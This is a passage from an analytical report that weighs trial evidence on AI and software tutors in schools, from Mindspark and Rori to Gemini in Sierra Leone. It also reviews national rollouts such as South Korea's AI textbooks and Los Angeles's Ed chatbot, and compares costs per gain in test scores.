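Students at the centres attended 90-minute sessions six days a week and spent half of each session at a computer. In the other half, an assistant taught them in groups of about 12 to 15, helped with homework and prepared them for school exams. The comparison students got no extra lessons. The result is therefore the combined effect of the software, the assistant and a great deal of extra time.

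Muralidharan and colleagues have good reason to think that the software produced most of Mindspark's gains. A separate trial in Delhi at about the same time offered similar students two hours of after-school group tutoring, six days a week, without software. It found no gain, so extra time with a tutor was evidently not enough. But Mindspark's assistants may have been necessary to keep students attending and working, and no group used the software without them. Mindspark is best understood as tutoring in addition to school, with an adult present throughout.

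### Chatbots as extra lessons in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori is a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp, which suits places where phones are common and computers are not. In a trial in Ghana, students used it on a phone for an hour a week for about eight months, studying on their own at school with staff on hand. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report that these students finished 0.36 standard deviations ahead of students without Rori.

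The comparison students went to the same kind of mathematics lessons but did not get the extra hour. That hour added up to some 30 hours of mathematics over eight months, and a workbook might have produced part of the gain. Rori also leads students through short lessons and sets of practice questions, much as older software does. The trial is good evidence that cheap, regular practice by phone helps, but weaker evidence that conversation with a language model does.

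De Simone and colleagues ran their own trial for the World Bank in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. They invited first-year students, typically 15 years old, from nine senior secondary schools to join an after-school English programme, and chose participants at random from the volunteers. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that used GPT-4. On average, they attended 72% of the sessions.

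Teachers had three days of training and supervised every session. They gave students an opening prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor, walked around to keep pairs on topic, and led a discussion at the end. They did not teach English directly. Power cuts and internet failures interrupted some sessions.

| Outcome | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|
| Whole test, including questions about AI and computers | 0.31 SD |
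| English questions | 0.24 SD |
| School's own English exam, covering the year's work | 0.21 SD |

People usually quote 0.31, but that figure includes students' knowledge of AI, which six weeks of using a chatbot will naturally increase. The school exam is the most convincing measure because the researchers did not write it and it covered much more than the sessions did.

A serious weakness is that many students did not take the final test. Of the 657 students who won a place, 422 (64%) took it, compared with 337 of the 671 (50%) in the comparison group. If the comparison students who took the test were weaker than those who didn't, the programme would look more effective than it was. The researchers recalculated the effect under cautious assumptions about the missing students and found that it remained positive, which is more reassuring about its direction than its size. Excluding one large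 school also reduces the effect on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and leaves it only marginally significant.

The comparison students got nothing extra, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the roughly 13 additional hours of English that a typical participant received. A third group, taught after school by the same teachers without computers, would have helped to separate them. The result supports using a chatbot to add tutoring to school, but it does not show that the chatbot could have replaced the supervising teachers or the children's English lessons.

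De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of the programme could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. They found that each session attended added about 0.03 SD, and multiplied this by the number of sessions in a year:

36 weeks × 2 sessions × 0.031 SD ≈ 2.2 SD

This assumes that students would learn as much in the seventieth session as in the seventh. They would have to stay just as interested all year and never run out of easy things to learn. Almost no education programme has produced effects that large, so the six-week result is the one to use.

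### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The trial most relevant to current AI and to the places with the worst teacher shortages took place in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, from October to December 2025. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results for 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Fab AI develops and tests educational technology for poor countries. The researchers randomly chose about half of the mathematics classes within each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a setting in which Google's Gemini asks questions and gives hints.

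Teachers in those classes used it for two of their four weekly mathematics lessons over eight weeks. Each lesson had the same structure:

1. The teacher introduced the topic and found out what students already knew.
2. Students worked in pairs on a tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles the next time.
3. The class discussed what the pairs had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

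The teachers also prepared the opening prompts. A monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical faults. All the teachers, including those in the comparison group, had the same one-day training.

Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead, with a wide plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote and ran the test, and half of its questions covered material from before or beyond the eight weeks, so it was broader than most researcher-made tests.

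Unlike Rori and the Nigerian programme, Gemini replaced ordinary lesson time. The plan included no extra time, but some classes may have added it. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average instead of the intended 12, and some used it for more than 24. Four 45-minute lessons a week for eight weeks come to 24 hours, so those classes must have either given all their mathematics time to Gemini or added more.

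The results were also very uneven:

| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 SD |
| Students one SD below the middle of the scale at the start | 0.06 SD |
| Students one SD above the middle | 0.45 SD |

The whole gain came from grade 8, and grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so chance may have played a part, but a ministry should not assume that younger students would benefit. Stronger students gained far more than weak ones, as they had in Nigeria. This is worrying for countries where many children are years behind, and Google and Fab AI acknowledge that better models alone will not fix it. Students' reading scores did not predict who gained, so trouble following a written conversation in English may not explain the gap. However, working in pairs may have hidden this problem, since a weak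 reader could rely on a partner.

Google and Fab AI equate the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This figure has the same flaw as "months of learning" because it depends on the assumption that students in poor countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year.

In Tennessee, most students had Khanmigo beside their exercises but rarely talked to it. Use was more encouraging in Sierra Leone, where 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours. The teacher had set aside lesson time and written the first question, so students did not have to remember to open the tutor. Students asked for direct answers in only about 5% of their conversations, weighted by length, though there is reason for some caution about the exact share because Google's own software sorted the conversations. Teachers said that preparing the lessons taught them new ways to explain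 fractions and place value. If so, part of the gain may have come from better teaching.

The trial tested Gemini as an aid to teachers who stayed in charge, so it cannot show what the same students would have learned with Gemini and a supervisor instead of a teacher. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as essential. The partners have begun similar trials elsewhere, including one in Indian science classes, which Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered in August as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*.

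### Gains and the quality of the teaching replaced

Technology has generally compared better with weak teaching than with good teaching. Gyan Shala's scripted lessons were far better than the software that displaced them. In Morazán, software roughly matched teachers in the lower grades and outperformed them where they knew least. Television schools helped most clearly where students would otherwise have stopped going to school.

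This pattern rests on a handful of studies that differ in country, decade and software, so it should be treated as approximate. The evidence from El Salvador is the strongest because children in all four grades used the same software in the same district, while their teachers knew much less of the material for the higher grades. But the older children also differed from the younger ones in other ways and took different tests, although the researchers converted the scores to a common scale.

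Most of the large gains, including those from Mindspark, Rori and the Nigerian programme, come from comparisons with students who got no extra lessons. They show that poor students can learn a lot from additional teaching with software, but not that software teaches better than a person. Only the trials in El Salvador, Gujarat and Sierra Leone, and the comparison between Mexican television schools and ordinary ones, provide much evidence on what happens when technology takes up time that a teacher could have used.

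No trial has yet put a language-model tutor in a classroom with a supervisor to keep order but no teacher, and followed the students for a year. Optimists think AI is most valuable in such classrooms. The older evidence suggests that it could work there for some subjects if the lessons follow a planned order and an adult makes sure that students do them. It is unknown whether a chatbot would do better there than offline Khan Academy or a recorded lecture.

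The table's last column shows which claim about replacing teachers each study tests. None tests the most modest claim, that software can take over tasks such as marking.

| Study | Adult present | Comparison condition | Test | Duration | Effect | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linden, during school | Teacher, who only managed the computers | Scripted lessons | School network's own | Half a school year | −0.57 SD | Software can run a class that has a teacher |
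| Linden, outside school | Same | No extra lessons | School network's own | A school year | 0.28 SD | Software can add tutoring to school |
| Büchel and colleagues, supervised software | Supervisor who gave no help with mathematics | No extra lessons; also extra lessons from a teacher | Researcher-made, based on the national syllabus | Six months | 0.21 SD; 0.06 SD above the teacher's lessons, not significant | Software can stand in where no teacher can be hired |
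| Büchel and colleagues, software with a teacher | Teacher | Same | Same | Six months | 0.24 SD; 0.09 SD above the teacher's lessons, marginally significant | Software can add tutoring to school |
| Fabregas and Navarro-Sola | One adult for all subjects | Often no secondary school | Education and earnings | Up to three years of school | Higher earnings in adulthood | Technology can stand in where no teacher can be hired |
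| Borghesan and Vasey | One adult for all subjects | Ordinary secondary schools | Mathematics and Spanish | One year | Significant gains | Technology can run a class that could have had teachers |
| China's satellite lectures | Rural class teacher | Students not reached by the programme | School results and later work | Followed for up to ten years | Better results at school and work | Technology can take over explanation while the teacher stays |
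| Global Learning XPRIZE | Village adult who charged the tablets | The same children before the programme | Reading, writing and arithmetic | 15 months | Share unable to read a word fell by about half | Software can stand in where there is no teacher |
| Pitchford's trial in Malawi | Class teacher | Usual lessons, or tablets without the mathematics program | Researcher-made, mostly on tablets | Eight weeks | Gains in the second and third years of school | Software can add individual practice to school |
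| Muralidharan and colleagues | Assistant who also taught small groups | No extra lessons | Independent of the software | Four and a half months | 0.37 SD in mathematics, 0.23 SD in Hindi | Software can add tutoring to school |
| Rori in Ghana | School staff | Ordinary lessons without the extra hour | Mathematics test | About eight months | 0.36 SD | Software can add tutoring to school |
| De Simone and colleagues | Teacher who supervised | No extra lessons | Researcher-made; also the school's exam | Six weeks | 0.24 SD in English; 0.21 SD on the school's exam | Software can add tutoring to school |
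| Google and Fab AI | Teacher who led the lesson | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Written by an outside company | Eight weeks | 0.26 SD | Software can tutor within a teacher's lessons |

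## Whether gains survive national programmes, and what they cost

The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone covered only 12 schools, all with technical help on site. A national programme has to work in thousands of schools that never volunteered for a trial, usually with far less help. Few governments have bought AI teaching tools on that scale. South Korea went furthest, but its parliament ended the main part of the programme five months after launch.

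### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government promised that AI textbooks would personalise learning, help prevent dropouts and reduce teachers' workload, according to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. The textbooks were not meant to make up for missing teachers. Teachers would stay in the classroom and spend less time presenting material. The Sun reports that the programme began with mathematics, English and computer science in March 2025, and that the government planned to cover most subjects by 2028.

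World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), from UNESCO's monitoring team, describes a pre-launch decision to hold back AI textbooks for Korean and home economics and to delay those for science and social studies until 2027. The education ministry also allocated $760 million over three years to train teachers to use digital technology.

But the ministry moved fast. A lawmaker, Kang Kyung-sook, told parliament that a printed textbook takes 33 months to write, review and prepare, while the AI textbooks took 18. South Korea's state auditors later found that the ministry had decided on the plan in seven internal meetings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. It ran no pilot and did not ask students, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks. Publishers started work before they had the technical standards and had to redesign their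 systems when the standards arrived.

A teachers' union and several civic groups sued the education minister in November 2024, objecting that the textbooks were compulsory and that the government had neglected children's privacy and other risks. In January 2025 the ministry relented and let each school decide for a year whether to use them. When the textbooks arrived, users complained about factual errors, technical faults and extra work. One student told Rest of World that the lessons did not suit his level, although the government's main promise had been that they would.

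The auditors checked how much students used the textbooks in the schools that had chosen them:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Schools that adopted the textbooks, first semester of 2025 | 37% |
| Students in those schools who used them on more than 10 days, March to May | 8.1% |
| Students in those schools who never logged in | 60% |
| Surveyed English and mathematics teachers who never used them or had stopped | 85.5% |
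| Schools that adopted the textbooks, second semester | 19% |

Only about 3% of students in the relevant grades nationwide used the digital textbooks on more than ten days in three months, assuming the schools that adopted them were of typical size. The most common reason teachers gave for not using them was that they were paper textbooks in digital form, with little added benefit.

The publishers' survey was more favourable. More than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). Both surveys can be right, because teachers who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, which leaves mostly satisfied users. One satisfied elementary teacher told Rest of World that the textbooks saved him time and helped struggling students, but that the government should have tested them and introduced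 them gradually.

Politics also played a large part. The textbooks were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, whom parliament impeached for trying to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had campaigned on scrapping them. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used the textbooks for at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong. Politics therefore helps explain which schools signed up and why the programme ended abruptly. It is less able to explain the low use in schools that had signed up, unless many signed up only to please local officials.

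On 4 August 2025 South Korea's parliament reclassified AI textbooks as supplementary material. Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* reports that schools could still use them but lost government support for the subscriptions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* predicted that fees would double from around 50,000 won to 100,000 won and that only 2% to 3% of schools would continue. In fact 19% continued, which was well above the prediction but half the earlier figure.

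Rest of World puts public spending at more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million), including equipment and teacher training, and the publishers' own investment at about 800 billion won. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) gives a later, higher estimate of public spending. The subscriptions would have cost even more. The ministry expected annual fees to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of about 2.8 trillion won ($2 billion) over the four years. It told local education authorities, without consulting them first, to pay the fees out of their general grants.

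About ten publishers sued the education minister for damages in June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Publishers File Multi-Billion Won Damages Lawsuit Against Government*, and Hong reports a claim of around 200 billion won. A Seoul court dismissed two related cases without ruling on their merits. One challenged the decision to let schools choose, as reported in Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토* (2026), and the other challenged the official notice on fees, according to the news agency Newspim (2026). The newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that companies that had built the textbooks laid off developers and cut investment.

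The government is still interested in buying AI for students. In December 2026 the ministry announced that university students would get free access to paid AI services from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026).

The audit measured how much students used the textbooks but not how much they learned. Nobody knows whether the few who used them regularly learned more than they would have from paper ones. A pilot with a comparison group could have shown this for a tiny fraction of the cost. The auditors told the ministry to run pilots before it introduces another kind of textbook.

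### Los Angeles and AllHere

The Los Angeles school district lost much less money on "Ed", the chatbot a former engineer had criticised for its handling of students' data. Ed was meant to help students study and help parents navigate the school system. Education Week (2024) reports that Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", and that the contract with AllHere, a small start-up, was worth up to $6 million over five years.

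The Los Angeles school district had paid $3 million by the time it dropped AllHere, the company that created its chatbot, Ed, about three months after unveiling it (Fortune, 2026). The district switched Ed off after AllHere furloughed staff (Los Angeles Times, *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*, 2024). AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The charges concern the company's dealings with investors, not the chatbot's use with students. When she was charged, the district still hoped to salvage Ed (Los Angeles Times, *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud*, 2024).

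The affair then reached Superintendent Alberto Carvalho. FBI agents searched his home and the district's headquarters in February 2026, and he resigned about four months later, CBS News' *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation* reports. Carvalho has said he had no role in choosing AllHere. According to LA School Report, The 74 found a meeting invitation suggesting that district staff were talking to the company five months before the contract vote, but could not confirm that the meeting took place.

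Ed did not last long enough to show whether it helped anyone learn. Its collapse shows that a supplier may disappear, a risk that trials rarely measure. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers stops working when the company goes bankrupt, while a printed textbook or a tablet with lessons stored on it still works. Los Angeles still had its teachers, so lessons continued, but a school that had used a chatbot to fill a vacant mathematics post would have lost its mathematics lessons immediately. Buying from a large company reduces this risk, though a large company can raise its prices or withdraw a product.

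### England, Estonia and El Salvador

England plans to offer AI tutoring to poor pupils. In 2024 the government stopped funding the National Tutoring Programme, which used human tutors. The new tools would stand in for a private tutor, not for a teacher. The government intends to develop them with teachers and test them in schools before releasing them.

Those tryouts could show whether the tools improve examination results if the government gives the tools first to some schools, chosen at random, and compares their results with those of schools still waiting. If it only checks that the tools are safe and that teachers like them, it will learn little about whether they work. Tes reported on 1 December 2026 that researchers consider the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking".

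Estonia's programme, AI Leap, started in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and about 3,000 teachers. The government and private companies share the cost. Students get a chatbot account, while teachers stay in charge and get training in how to use AI in their subjects. Most Estonian teenagers were already using chatbots for schoolwork, so one aim is to teach them to keep thinking for themselves when they do.

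Researchers at the University of Tartu are studying Estonia's AI Leap programme, whereas South Korea arranged no such study of its own programme. But nearly all of Estonia's upper secondary schools joined AI Leap at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. The researchers can follow how students use the chatbot and how their work changes, but they will find it hard to separate the programme's effect from that of the chatbots students would have used anyway.

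El Salvador's agreement with xAI is the most ambitious of the three. Officially, xAI's chatbot Grok will assist teachers. The announcement promised new methods and data on using AI in classrooms, but no trial with a comparison group. Safety is a particular concern because Grok posted messages praising Hitler in July 2025, five months before the agreement, and xAI apologised.

El Salvador could still arrange a good evaluation cheaply. It cannot connect 5,000 schools on the same day, so a lottery could decide which go first. The supervised Khan Academy lessons in Morazán are an unusually good standard for comparison, and a useful trial would test whether Grok does better than they did.

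| Programme | Students | Intended role | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Some grades, in three subjects | Assist teachers | No pilot; auditors later measured use |
| Los Angeles | The whole district | Assist students and parents | Closed after about three months |
| England | Up to 450,000 a year | Stand in for private tutors | School tests planned before release |
| Estonia | About 20,000 in the first year | Assist teachers and teach students to use AI | University study without an obvious comparison group |
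| El Salvador | More than a million | Tutor students alongside teachers | No comparison group announced |

None of the five governments and districts bought AI to run classes that had no teacher, so even if all the current programmes succeed, they will provide only indirect evidence about whether AI can fill vacant teaching posts.

### What a given gain costs

Governments could accept a small gain if it were cheap enough. A simple way to compare programmes is to work out what each charges for a gain of 0.1 SD:

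cost per 0.1 SD = (yearly cost per student ÷ effect in SD) × 0.1

Oreopoulos and Low estimate that Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year in Tennessee. The effect was roughly 0.07 SD, so a gain of 0.1 SD cost about $21. Human tutoring that costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD costs $1,000 for the same gain, nearly fifty times as much.

Human tutoring looks even more expensive in large programmes, where its effects tend to be smaller. The table applies the same calculation to the 0.16 SD effect that Kraft and colleagues found for large American programmes and to the two kinds of tutoring that Bhatt, Chau and colleagues studied in 2023–24.

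| Programme | Yearly cost per student | Effect | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Tennessee | $15 | 0.07 SD | $21 |
| Human tutoring, typical trial | $3,000 | 0.30 SD | $1,000 |
| Human tutoring, large programme | $3,000 | 0.16 SD | About $1,900 |
| American districts, standard tutoring | $2,000 | 0.055 SD | About $3,600 |
| American districts, cheaper version | $1,200 | 0.085 SD | About $1,400 |

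The $21 figure is uncertain because the plausible range for the effect in Tennessee, over the two years combined, runs from slightly below zero to about 0.13 SD. If the true effect were at the top of that range, a gain of 0.1 SD would cost about $12, but if it were at the bottom, the district's spending would have produced no gain.

The $15 also covers only the licence. That is the right figure for the Tennessee schools, which already paid an adult to run remedial sessions and would have done so anyway. A school without such sessions would have to pay for the adult too. If it held half-hour sessions every school day for 36 weeks, or 90 hours a year, and paid a supervisor $25 an hour, the supervisor would cost $375 per student in a group of six. Adding the licence brings the total to $390, so a gain of 0.1 SD would cost about $560 per student. In a class of 24, the same gain would cost about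 $155 per student, if students practised and gained as much as in the smaller group.

AI companies often point out that their models are getting cheaper, and Oreopoulos and Low expect that licences may get cheaper too. But in the small group, a free licence would reduce the cost only from $390 to $375.

Devices can also cost more than the software. Prosecutors at South Korea's competition authority accuse four companies of rigging bids for digital-textbook tablets (박, 2026, *디지털교과서 태블릿 650억 입찰담합 의혹…공정위, 4개사 제재 착수*). The bids covered more than 200,000 tablets and were worth about 65 billion won, or a little over 300,000 won (around $230) per tablet. A tablet that lasts four years would cost about $58 a year, nearly four times as much as the licence. If the accusation is true, a fair price would have been lower, but schools also have to pay for repairs, charging and an internet connection.

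Even when the cost per 0.1 SD is low, a school cannot reach 0.3 SD just by buying more licences, because a second licence for the same student adds nothing. The student would have to practise more. At the 0.0072 SD per hour that Oreopoulos and Low estimate, a gain of 0.3 SD would take about 42 hours a year, while students in the programme averaged 10.8 hours in the second and better year. Quadrupling that would need more time in the school day and more hours of supervision, and students might well learn less in the later hours than in the first ones.

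With $3,000, a school could give one student a human tutor or buy licences for 200. The licences would produce far more learning in total, but a student three years behind would barely notice a gain of 0.07 SD. Oreopoulos and Low say their comparison is not an argument for replacing tutors or teachers. They recommend the software to districts that already pay for remedial sessions, and warn that other districts may not get the support the researchers provided.

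### Where schools have little money or electricity

Low-income countries spent an average of about $55 per learner in 2022, according to *Education Finance Watch* (2024), a report by the World Bank and UNESCO. Lower-middle-income countries spent $309 and high-income countries about $8,500. The $15 Tennessee licence would use more than a quarter of the $55. A licence and a tablet for every child would cost $73 per child a year, more than low-income countries' total spending per learner.

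If eight children take turns with each tablet, the hardware costs about $7 per child per year instead of $58. Malawi is using shared, solar-charged tablets to bring onebillion's software to its state primary schools. The lessons are stored on the tablets, so the children do not need the internet.

Most language-model tutors need an internet connection. UNESCO's 2023 report on technology in education found that a quarter of the world's primary schools had no electricity, and that only 40% of primary schools and 50% of lower secondary schools had an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated in 2024 that 27% of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Places without power or internet often cannot find teachers either, since it is hard to persuade a teacher to live in a village without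 power.

Rori partly avoids the problem because it works on an ordinary phone with a slow connection. But somebody still has to own the phone, charge it and pay for data. A ministry that leaves this to families will reach better-off children first.

Low wages also make human tutors cheaper relative to software. A tablet costs about as much in Malawi as in Tennessee, but an hour of an adult's time costs far less. If a school can hire a young person with secondary education for $1 an hour, 90 hours of teaching in a group of six cost $15 per child, as much as the American licence. Software may then have no price advantage over a human tutor, although the tutor still has to know the subject, and subject knowledge is where software did best in Morazán.

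Estimates from poor countries can nevertheless be very high. De Simone and colleagues calculated that their chatbot programme in Nigeria produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of schooling for every $100. That figure has the same fault as "months of learning", and it depends on a gain made over six weeks that may not last.

The ratings of the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel are a better guide for ministries. The World Bank and several aid agencies set up this group of researchers to compare what education programmes achieve for their cost. In 2020 the panel rated software that adapts to a child's level as a "good buy", but only where schools already had the hardware. It rated spending on laptops, tablets and computers alone as a "bad buy". Most trials of language-model tutors came later, so the "good buy" rating applies to older software.

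The panel's 2023 report gave its top rating, "great buy", to two ways of improving ordinary teaching. One is to give teachers detailed lesson plans, matching materials and regular coaching, much as Gyan Shala did in Gujarat. The other is to group children by what they can already do instead of by age. Both depend on the teachers or assistants a country can find, but neither needs electricity in the classroom.
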